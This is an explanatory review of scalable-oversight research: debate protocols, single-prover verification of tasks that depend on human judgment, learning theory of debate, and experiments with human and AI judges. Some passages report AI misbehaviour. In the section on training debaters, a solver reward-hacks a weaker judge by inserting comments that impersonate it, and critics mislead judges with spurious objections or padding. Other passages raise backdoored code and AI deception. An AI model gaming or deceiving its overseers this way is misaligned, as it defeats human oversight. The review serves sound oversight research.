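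A strategy is *dominant* if no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. If Alice has a suitable decomposition, she wins every debate by answering truthfully, however Bob plays. If she answers falsely, sampling lets Bob catch her with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ in each debate, however she splits her claims. The weights depend only on the argument she has just presented, so Bob, unlike the estimator, does not have to see her strategy first.

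Bob's sampling isn't strictly dominant in a single debate, because if he knew that Alice always lied about the first paper, he would do better to pick that paper every time. But over enough repetitions the sampling strategy wins almost surely, so no other strategy could do noticeably better. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to make training much more stable, though they report no training experiments.

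The guarantee also applies to each question separately, because the proof traces one false answer down to a person's verdict without averaging over other questions. If Alice answers nearly everything truthfully but lies about one important matter, she is as likely to be exposed on that matter as any other liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, but the new protocol shows that it is unnecessary for this class of problems.

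Bob needs little ability for this. He never has to judge whether a sub-claim is true, and a short program could calculate the weights for a majority vote and make the random choices. In that case the procedure is closer to an audit than to a contest between equals. Li and colleagues ask whether a better protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### A limit on any such protocol

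Li and colleagues also prove that, for this class of problems, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box. They combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who sees the whole tree of sub-claims, may talk to Alice, and may ask up to $m$ questions about human judgment. If the sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every split, a checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever people's answers turn out to be, needs

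$$m\ge(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$, any checker needs at least 52 questions to be 90% reliable, and the new protocol uses 147. In general, the protocol's question count is within a constant factor of the minimum, apart from the extra repetitions needed to make errors extremely rare.

The proof places the errors where the checker is least likely to look. At a split with sensitivity $\rho$, some overturning set receives at most $1/\rho$ of the checker's attention. The same argument applies within each sub-claim in that set, so after $d$ levels the neglected questions receive at most $\rho^{-d}$ of the attention. Reversing people's answers to only those questions reverses the conclusion, but a checker that asks $m$ questions notices with probability at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

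Doubly-efficient debate needs to ask a person only one question. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the combined work of Bob and the judge and so counts Bob's predictions of human judgment as questions. The theorem also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are distinct and that people's answers can form any pattern. Real answers are related, and the limit would not apply to a protocol that exploited those relations.

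Li and colleagues conclude that theorists will have to relax the black-box assumption to make further progress. They doubt that algebraic methods like Shamir's could be adapted to human judgment. They also note that the robustness condition in one of the new single-prover protocols is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity.

### Which arguments are stable?

A long mathematical proof is the clearest hard case. If a proof has 1,000 essential steps, its sensitivity is 1,000, and grouping the steps does not lower it. Splitting the proof into ten parts in each of three rounds gives a sensitivity of 10 per round, which multiplies to 1,000 over the three rounds. When only one step is false, finding it by sampling takes about as many checks as reading the whole proof.

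This may matter little for mathematics, because developers can often have a program check formal proofs. It matters more for arguments that have the structure of a proof but depend on human judgment. If each of 1,000 essential steps independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only 37%. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway, which is sensible but doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular conclusion is true.

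The protocols resolve Barnes and Christiano's factoring example in the same unsatisfying way. The claim that none of a million ranges contains a factor has a sensitivity of a million, so Bob can reject it without factoring anything. He would also reject it if the number were prime and Alice had honestly ruled out every range. Alice would then need a different argument, such as one based on the fast test for primes.

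This is why Barnes, in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, denied that the protocol solves her original examples. She thinks the problem was always to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since anyone can avoid being fooled by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated. She wants a protocol that accepts a sensitive argument if the debaters could quickly find a flaw if there were one, and rejects it otherwise.

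An empirical case built on many studies fits much better, but usually only in part. A majority vote among 99 papers has a sensitivity of only about 3.9, but each paper may depend on 20 things that must all be right, such as genuine data and working code, which gives that level a sensitivity of 20. Multiplying the two gives about 78, compared with 1,980 checks for the whole tree. The saving is large, but it all comes from the vote, so exposing a false paper once Bob has picked it is no easier than before.

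Agreement on the rule for combining the evidence is also essential. Suppose journals publish only the studies that support an assumption. Every paper on Alice's list may then be correct, and most of them may really support the assumption, even though it is false. Bob cannot catch her because none of her sub-claims is false. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that correct answers to the sub-claims always give the correct conclusion. A judge would have to establish that before the debate, which may be the hardest part in a contested field.

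Important oversight questions include both kinds. We judge whether a drug works or a policy reduces poverty from many partly independent observations. Checking whether an AI-written program contains a hidden backdoor is more like checking a proof, since one malicious function among 10,000 makes the claim of safety false. Whether an AI system would ever deceive its users is a similar question, and among those for which people most want scalable oversight. Other questions fit neither pattern well. In the same discussion, the researcher Jacob Pfau gave the example of whether a textbook proves one theorem by using another, when the judge cannot see the proof. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and he found it unclear what independent evidence would look like.

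Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The human debates at OpenAI give some reason for doubt, because the honest arguments there also depended on many steps. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Developers can sometimes change the question so that it has a stable answer. Instead of claiming that none of 10,000 functions is malicious, Alice could claim that the program can do no serious harm as long as at least one of five safeguards works. If she says that all five work but the program can still do serious harm, all five must have failed, so Bob can expose her by picking any of them. The sensitivity at that step is 1, the lowest possible value. The people who set up the debate still have to be right that one working safeguard is enough, and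 showing that a particular safeguard works may again require a long chain of essential steps.

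## Verification with one prover instead of two debaters

Debate needs two equally able models that both have an incentive to debate, and at least one of them has to argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on these conditions, so they asked how much a judge can verify by questioning a single untrusted AI.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a much weaker judge that a claim is true. The judge's advantage is that it can ask random questions the prover cannot foresee.

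Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind judge that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the judge has good reason to believe the claim, despite still being unable to see the difference.

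Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove its answers to a judge program written by hand. They tested the idea on greatest common divisors. For example, if a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60 is 12, it can add that 12 = 3 × 84 − 4 × 60. The judge checks that this equation holds and that 12 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 84 − 4 × 60, so none is larger than 12.

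Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates recorded conversations that ended with the judge accepting. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the judge accepts. They regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely, as an implementation of the second method.

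Such a model can prove its answers on most questions, but not all. The judge rejects wrong answers with high probability on every question, whichever model supplies them. If the model convinces the judge on 95% of questions, and the judge accepts any wrong answer with probability at most 1%, then the model is right at least 94% of the time. More usefully, someone who needs a particular answer can check it instead of relying on the average. The method requires a task where a program can verify correct answers.

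### Why human judgment breaks the classical result

Shamir's theorem (IP = PSPACE) lets a judge verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE with a single prover, provided that a program can completely define the task. The theorem's proof fails for tasks that depend on human judgment, because it evaluates formulas at numbers for which that judgment is undefined.

No method can fix this for all tasks. A *succinct argument* is a protocol that requires far less work from the judge than the task takes and only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no such protocol works for every task that consults a random oracle, a black box whose answers are like independent coin tosses. The result holds even if the judge and the prover exchange many messages.

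The contract with 10,000 passages shows why. It is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every passage. A dishonest prover can follow the whole procedure but falsely report that the lawyer approves of one passage. The rest of its record is true and consistent, so the judge can expose the lie only by asking a lawyer about that passage. If the judge asks about 100 passages at random, there is a 1% chance that they include the one the prover lied about.

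Human judgments are related to one another, unlike the answers of a random oracle. The theorem therefore does not rule out protocols that exploit structure in the task or in people's answers, and Chen and colleagues built one of each kind.

### Spot checks for robust tasks

A task is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction ε of people's answers never changes the final output. To defend a false output, a prover then has to misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers, so the judge can find a false one by random checks. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the later questions are recomputed after each change, and only answers that someone altered count toward ε. An early lie that leads to a hundred different follow-up questions therefore counts as one change.

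The cheapest protocol for robust tasks uses cryptography:

1. The prover carries out the whole task, records every question and answer, and sends the judge a *hash* of the record. This is a short fingerprint, chosen so that nobody can feasibly find two records that share it.
2. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the prover gives a short proof that it knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the record contains the questions the task requires and leads to the claimed output.
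3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them and proves that they belong to the record it fingerprinted.
4. The judge puts those questions to a person and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

The prover must commit to the whole record before it learns which entries the judge will check. With ε = 1%, the judge asks people 200 questions, whether the full task involves ten thousand questions or ten billion. If the claim is false, more than 1% of the recorded answers are false, and the chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This is well below the theorem's bound, under which a false claim passes at most half the time. Asking 459 questions lowers the maximum chance of a miss to 1%, and asking 1,000 lowers it to about 1 in 23,000.

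This protocol has *computational soundness*, meaning it is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. A prover that could find two records with the same fingerprint could cheat, and nobody has proved that finding them is infeasible. Chen and colleagues also give protocols with *statistical soundness*, which holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols replace the fingerprint and Kilian's method with an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the judge reads only a few entries of a long record. If the record differs from every record that would support the claim in more than a fraction ε of its entries, the judge rejects it with high probability. If the claim is false and the task is robust, the true record differs by at least that much.

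A proof of proximity assumes that the judge can look up entries in a fixed record, but here the judge has to ask the prover for each one. A person can confirm that an answer is right, but the judge must also confirm that the task requires that question. If the questions depend only on the input, an ordinary interactive proof can establish this, because checking which questions the task requires then involves no human judgment.

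When questions come in rounds and later ones depend on earlier answers, the prover could choose which earlier answers to report after seeing what the judge wants to check. To prevent this, the prover first sends a *checksum* for each round that summarizes its questions and answers. Two different records can have the same checksum, but not if both are close to the correct one, so the prover cannot switch between nearby versions. The judge then works from the last round to the first, using one proof of proximity for each.

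| Version | Questions to people | Judge's computing time | Secure against |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions known from the input | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | Any prover |
| Questions in d rounds | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Hash and Kilian's method | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial-time provers |

The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. Here n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions in the task, and D is the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Security against every prover takes a lot of computing time. With a million questions and ε = 1%, εℓD is 10,000 times D, while the computing time of the cryptographic version hardly depends on the size of the task.

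*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, November 2026) removes the need for a conversation between the prover and the judge. The prover maintains a short proof and updates it after each step, which suits an AI system that works with a user over a long period. For robust tasks, the judge needs a secret key that hides which answers it will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that a judge with no secret and no random choices cannot verify the work with few questions and a short public setup.

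### Are real tasks robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and an output that depends on a few of their answers is unreliable. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust.

Repetition alone does not achieve this. If five lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, the record contains 50,000 answers. To hide one bad passage that all five would reject, the prover has to falsify three of those five answers, or 0.006% of the record. Without repetition it had to falsify one answer in 10,000, or 0.01%, so repetition makes the task slightly less robust. Finding the lie by random checks would take about 33,000 questions, more than the original task required. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general method.

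Asking several people reduces scattered human errors, but if every lawyer has learned the same mistaken rule, all five give the same wrong answer, and so does the lawyer who runs the spot check. This is not an error under the theorem, because people's answers are correct by definition. Robustness protects the output from shared mistakes only if they affect at most a fraction ε of the answers.

The protocol suits claims about proportions much better. Suppose a prover claims that people would find at least 90% of the passages readable, and the true figure is 85%. At least 5% of its recorded answers must be false, so 40 questions give the same 13% chance of a miss as before. If the true figure is 89.99%, one false answer among 10,000 is enough to support the claim. Chen and colleagues' definition requires that no possible input to the task have a true figure so close to the threshold. Their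 proof requires this only for the input at hand, and Goldwasser and Kalai state this weaker condition.

An honest prover may also fail. The judge rejects a claim after a single mismatch, and the theorem assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. If the prover's predictions of what people will say are wrong on 1% of questions, 200 checks will expose at least one mismatch about 87% of the time, even if the task's output would be unaffected. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but only if the honest prover's error rate is well below ε, which may be hard to achieve. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments by Saunders and others in which each person judged one step of an argument, and their judgments varied widely.

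### One question to a low-degree oracle

The other protocol of Chen and colleagues assumes that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, rather than requiring robustness. It relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree k agree on at most k points, so a polynomial that gives one wrong answer differs from the correct one almost everywhere.

Suppose an oracle squares numbers and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 is kept. The task queries the oracle on 3 and then on 5. The prover encodes the questions in the polynomial $G(z)=2z+1$, so that $G(1)=3$ and $G(2)=5$, and the answers in $F(z)=(2z+1)^2$, so that $F(1)=9$ and $F(2)=25$. It commits to both polynomials and proves that the task gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random number, say 10. The prover reveals that $G(10)=21$ and $F(10)=37$,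 and the judge checks these values by asking the oracle for the square of 21, which is 37.

To claim that the square of 5 is 26, the prover would have to commit to a different $F$. That polynomial could agree with the correct one on at most two of the 101 numbers, so the judge would almost certainly notice. Real protocols choose from far more numbers. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and $2^{128}$ numbers to choose from, a judge making a single query misses a lie with probability at most about $3\times10^{-31}$. The guarantee is computational because a prover with enough computing power to break the commitment could change its polynomials afterwards.

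It is unclear whether human judgment has any such structure. The judge's query, 21, was not one of the task's questions. In the contract example, the corresponding query would be a numerical blend of many passages, which no lawyer could assess. The same obstacle prevents Shamir's proof from working with human judgment. An approximate fit would not be enough either. If a polynomial matched people's answers on 99% of questions, the protocol would also verify its wrong answers on the other 1%.

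Databases fit the protocol better, because a standard construction extends any database to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so a trusted party may have to process the whole database to answer the judge's one query. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

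### Signed answers

Another way around the impossibility result is for the oracle to cryptographically sign each answer, so that the prover cannot make up answers. Goldwasser and Kalai show that a judge can then verify a task without asking the oracle anything, even if the result depends on every answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* uses signatures to keep the prover's evidence private as well, and proves that without them neither a single prover nor a debate can guarantee this privacy for every task. For example, if the judge has to ask a laboratory whether a secret molecule passes a test, the question reveals the molecule.

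Signatures save the judge effort, but a lawyer would still have to assess and sign a verdict on each of the 10,000 passages, which is the labour that scalable oversight is meant to avoid. The method is more promising for databases and other sources where answering many questions takes little work.

### What the second debater adds

In doubly-efficient debate, the honest opponent finds the bad passage in the contract, so one question to a lawyer can settle the dispute even though the task is not robust. Without that opponent, the judge has to search at random, so the method is limited to tasks where random search works.

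The condition for random search is closely related to the one in the latest debate protocol. Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness limits fractional block sensitivity, their measure of how easily errors overturn a conclusion, to about 1/ε. If overturning the output takes at least a fraction ε of the ℓ answers, assigning each answer a weight of 1/(εℓ) ensures that every overturning set has a total weight of at least 1, while the weights of all the answers sum to 1/ε. With ε = 1%, the sensitivity is at most 100.

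An argument can have low sensitivity without being robust. The earlier argument, which needs one essential premise and a majority of 99 papers, has a sensitivity of only 4.9 when Alice lists 66 of the papers as supporting, because Bob can give the premise extra weight and pick it about 20% of the time. But one false answer out of 100 can overturn the conclusion, and a judge who samples all the answers equally has only a 1% chance of picking the premise.

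Li and colleagues nevertheless consider the two frameworks incomparable overall. The single prover has to carry out the entire task and record every answer, whereas Alice only has to answer the sub-claims along the path Bob chooses. The single-prover protocol also requires everyone to agree on an explicit description of the whole computation before it starts. A debate requires them to fix only the rule for combining sub-claims in advance, and Alice can decide how to break down each claim when she reaches it. This matters for tasks that people do not know how to do, because nobody can write down the procedure for the prover to follow. Chen and colleagues list such tasks as an open problem for their approach, along with which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for it.

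## Learning to debate, fallible judges and the experiments

The debate theorems prove that honest debaters have a winning strategy, but they don't show that training would find it. Chess also has a fixed outcome under perfect play, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find the moves. The kind of equilibrium a protocol guarantees affects how easy training should be, but developers also need to know how quickly two debaters improve and what they learn from a judge who makes mistakes. A few theorists have studied these questions, and experimenters have begun to train debaters.

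### Debate as a repeated game

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), by Chen, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Princeton, New York University and Amazon, treats debate as a game that two players repeat many times. In each round, each player chooses one of $N$ possible speeches, and a fixed table gives the rewards, between 0 and 1, for every pair of speeches. If a speech is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters, $N$ is $2^{1000}$, so no player can try every speech.

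A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by giving the same speech in every round, choosing the best one in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret tends to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

Chen and colleagues give each player an optimisation oracle, a black box that returns the best speech against everything the opponent has played so far. (This oracle is separate from the one that represents human judgment.) A player who always gives the best reply to the past is predictable, so with the oracle alone regret can still be of order $\sqrt N$. Chen and colleagues therefore add a random amount to each speech's past total before the oracle picks the highest. Regret after $T$ rounds is then at most of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For 1,000-bit speeches, $\ln N$ is about 693, so the average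 regret falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

The oracle is a very strong assumption, because the best reply to a false argument may be the one that exposes its flaw. Neither debater can feasibly find that reply when the argument is obfuscated, but the theorem's oracle finds it in one step.

In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), at Princeton and Microsoft Research, also assume that only $r$ of the speeches are good. Each of these earns more than any other speech, whatever the opponent does, but the player doesn't know which they are. The researchers bound a stricter measure, swap regret, which is what a player would have gained by replacing every use of each speech with a substitute chosen for that speech. The bound is of order $\sqrt{T r^3\log r}$, and the computing time per round doesn't depend on $N$. If all players keep swap regret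 low, play converges to a *correlated equilibrium*, where no player gains by deviating even after learning which move the equilibrium assigns them.

With ten good speeches, the average swap regret falls to 0.1 after about 230,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. But Buzaglo and colleagues suggest thinking of the good speeches as the grammatical sentences, and there are far too many grammatical sentences for a bound that grows with $r^3$ to be useful. A speech that is good in this sense may also be false, since the table contains only rewards.

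Chen and colleagues ran a small test on 100 easy reading questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. They added randomness to the debaters' choice of words, to the scores the debaters saw, or to both. The judge chose the right answer more often in all three versions, but the improvement was statistically significant only when they added randomness to both, and only narrowly (p = 0.045, one-tailed). Adding randomness to a chatbot is also very different from giving it a best-response oracle.

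### Learning an unknown judge

In both of these models the oracle already has access to the judge's rewards. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, instead make the judge the thing that debaters have to learn. None of the four was at an AI lab. Each round of their model has four steps:

1. A yes-or-no question arrives, and the first debater, the Proposer, predicts the answer.
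2. The Proposer and the second debater, the Responder, take turns giving arguments from a finite set.
3. The judge announces which answer the debate supports.
4. The true answer stays hidden, and the next question arrives.

The debaters know a list of possible judges but not which one they face. For each judge on the list, the true answer to a question is the one that a perfect Proposer could defend against any reply. A mistake is a wrong prediction in step 1.

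The *debate learning dimension* of a list of judges is the most mistakes that any sequence of questions and verdicts can force on the best pair of debaters who cooperate and don't choose at random. Computing it requires a tree of everything the debaters could do and every consistent reply. Each path through the tree is scored by counting the mistakes under whichever remaining judge makes the count highest. The calculation has to carry past mistakes forward because the debaters never find out which predictions were wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that such debaters can learn with a limited number of mistakes exactly when this dimension is finite.

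### Opposed and cooperating debaters

In the usual debate game, the Responder aims only to win. Lechner and colleagues show that a Responder with this aim may learn nothing, because it loses every round against a perfect Proposer whatever it does. All its strategies are then equally good in the worst case, including always agreeing with the Proposer.

In their example, there is one question and the Proposer has two arguments. The good argument makes the judge give the right answer, while after the bad one the judge accepts whatever the Responder says. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If the Responder is agreeable, the Proposer wins, so it never changes its answer and makes a mistake in every round. The remedy is to hold the Responder responsible only for debates it could have won. The number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two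 debaters' regrets, which in this example averages at most 1.5.

Even this objective does not guarantee learning. A second example has one special question and endlessly many ordinary ones. The judge gives the right answer to the special question whatever the debaters say. The answer to every ordinary question is no, but to win, the Proposer must also guess which of two arguments works for that question. Against a good Responder, it loses half its debates on new ordinary questions, and no strategy can guarantee fewer losses. A Proposer that tosses a coin on the special question also loses half, so it counts as optimal by the worst-case standard. If the special question comes up 1,000 times in a row, this Proposer makes about 500 mistakes, although the judge gives it the answer every time. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they remember the first verdict.

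Lechner and colleagues describe learning in such cases as impossible for opposed debaters, but the proof doesn't establish that. A Proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret as the one that tosses coins, yet it makes at most one mistake. The example shows only that the objective doesn't distinguish a Proposer that learns from one that doesn't.

They suggest that training cooperating debaters may be promising. But their debaters share the goal of predicting the truth, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems that developers can't trust to have that goal. Developers also can't reward correct predictions directly, since they don't know the true answers.

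### What wrong verdicts cost

Lechner and colleagues also allow the judge up to $k$ wrong verdicts. They prove that for every $d$, some list of judges with debate learning dimension $d$ forces even cooperating debaters to make on the order of $dk$ mistakes.

The proof uses a single question and $4d$ arguments. Either the answer is no and no argument convinces the judge otherwise, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument proves it. The debaters can try two arguments per round. With $d=10$ and $k=20$, there are 40 arguments.

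| | Judge never wrong | Up to 20 wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tries needed per argument | 1 | 21 |
| Rounds needed to test all arguments | 20 | 420 |
| Mistakes forced on debaters who don't randomise | 10 | 210 |

Both answers remain possible until the debaters have finished testing, so at least half of their predictions can turn out wrong. Debaters who randomise make fewer mistakes on average. The published proof puts their expected number of mistakes at almost 200, but it treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely throughout, even though "no" becomes more likely with each argument that has failed 21 times. With that correction, the best random strategy makes about 117 mistakes on average in this construction, which is still proportional to $dk$. For any list of judges, Lechner and colleagues give a random strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average, or 3,200 here.

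In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the answer after each prediction. If up to $k$ of those answers are wrong, a good learner makes at most $k$ mistakes plus a term of order $\sqrt{kL}+L$, where $L$ is the counterpart of $d$. For $L=10$ and $k=20$, that is about 44 with the omitted constants set to 1. This differs from debate because an answer is direct evidence, whereas a lost debate may only mean that the debaters chose the wrong argument.

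In this construction, the judge errs only on the one argument that matters. If it instead erred at random in 5% of rounds, the debaters could try each pair of arguments five times and take the majority verdict. After 100 rounds, they would have the right answer with about 98% probability. Random errors prevent learning only when they are frequent. In another of the paper's examples, an accurate judge supports the right answer in three quarters of debates, because the debaters can't know which arguments will mislead it. If a random third of its verdicts are replaced by the wrong answer, that share falls to half, and the verdicts contain no information.

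### Is the AI's advantage computation or knowledge?

Lechner and colleagues also dispute what earlier debate theory assumes about AI. They appeal to the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physical device. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. They think AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has more likely learned regularities in natural proteins than solved such a problem. They conclude that an AI's advantage over people probably lies mostly in facts it has learned, so theories of oversight should concentrate on learning.

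This is a good objection to the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. It is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater needs only polynomial time. A system that can check 10,000 contract passages while a lawyer reads one has a large computational advantage without solving any intractable problem.

Their own model doesn't capture learned facts very well either. The judge's rule determines all the true answers, so the debaters learn only about the judge. Like the earlier models, it leaves out knowledge such as an experienced physicist's well-founded hunch, which no argument could prove to a layperson.

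### Experiments that hide a text

Most early experiments limited the judge's information rather than its computing power. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes, which the software verified. The researchers, from New York University, Cohere and Anthropic, recruited 12 members of the university's debate team. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), from University College London, Anthropic and other organisations, used questions from the same collection with AI debaters. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent.

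| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

These experiments test whether a judge can decide correctly after reading a small part of a long story. Human debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average. This measure resembles debate query complexity, which counts the bits a judge must read, but the story is a trustworthy source that neither debater can alter. One quote can often refute a lie about it, so obfuscated arguments are unlikely to arise.

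Theorems about honest debaters assume that they play well and that the judge follows their arguments. Michael and colleagues found that, in human debates the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%, with some debates having both faults. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued dishonestly. Judges were right 87% of the time when it advised them dishonestly and only 74% when it was honest, which helps explain why debate had no advantage over consultancy.

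Khan and colleagues also tested the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They made debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would prefer. This helped debaters more when they argued for right answers than for wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy rose. When the judge heard from a single consultant instead, making the consultant more persuasive lowered accuracy. The claim therefore held for debaters that were only mildly optimized to win, on questions where quotes can settle disputes.

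### Judges who see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) made the judge less capable instead of less informed. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science, and hid a text from the judge in only three of the tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. On the other six tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

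This setting is closer to the theory, where the judge knows the question but can't work out the answer. It still doesn't test the main guarantees, because the researchers prompted existing models to debate instead of training them to. As they point out, the guarantees of accurate verdicts hold only once training has converged.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), working outside the large labs, investigated when debate helps. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 14 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the solver. Debate had no effect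 on the other two pairs.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Doubly-efficient debate assumes both conditions. In all five pairs, either both conditions held or neither did, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one alone is enough. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, although complexity theorists think further moves let a judge decide harder problems.

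### Training the debaters

In August 2026, another Google DeepMind team studied the effects of training debaters at length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the team also trained the solver model as a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell.

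The baseline solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. The baseline's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and training on true answers. The two-point gain is small, but stability matters more where nobody has true answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

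This directly tests whether training finds the honest strategy, and the result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, including those about correct solutions, by writing at length for a judge that favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think players will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar study by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. The worst case in Lechner and colleagues' theorem, where errors fall exactly where they do most harm, is more plausible when a debater is training to find those errors.

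The researchers also tested a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. This suggests that an honest strategy that works may exist but be hard to learn. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, an extra round helped, whereas the rebuttals in Elasky and colleagues' study did not.

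The scoring rule also differs from that of doubly-efficient debate, where one wrong step is enough to lose. Here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a flawed solution can still count as correct if it ends in the right number.

Hao Lang and others combined debate with weak supervision in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). They had strong models debate each question, trained a weak model on true labels with the debate as added context, and then used its predictions as labels to train the strong model. They report that, on language tasks from the OpenAI study, this worked better than using weak labels made without the debates.

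### Judges with beliefs and biases

Debate theory usually defines the right answer by human judgment. Two studies from October 2026 used questions with known answers and found that judges' errors have patterns.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), who worked mostly at universities and institutes in Argentina and Europe, recruited 507 people as judges for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were scientific and unfamiliar, and about half of the judges were led to start with a false general belief. The judges' accuracy in choosing between two answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A single adviser produced no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

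An accuracy of 57.6% is a real improvement but still a poor basis for training. If every judge had an independent 57.6% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote among about 115 judges would be right 95% of the time. But people share false beliefs, so on some questions adding judges makes the majority less accurate. Carro and colleagues used weighted voting to raise the accuracy of human judges from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of their group methods significantly helped the AI judges, even with more judges.

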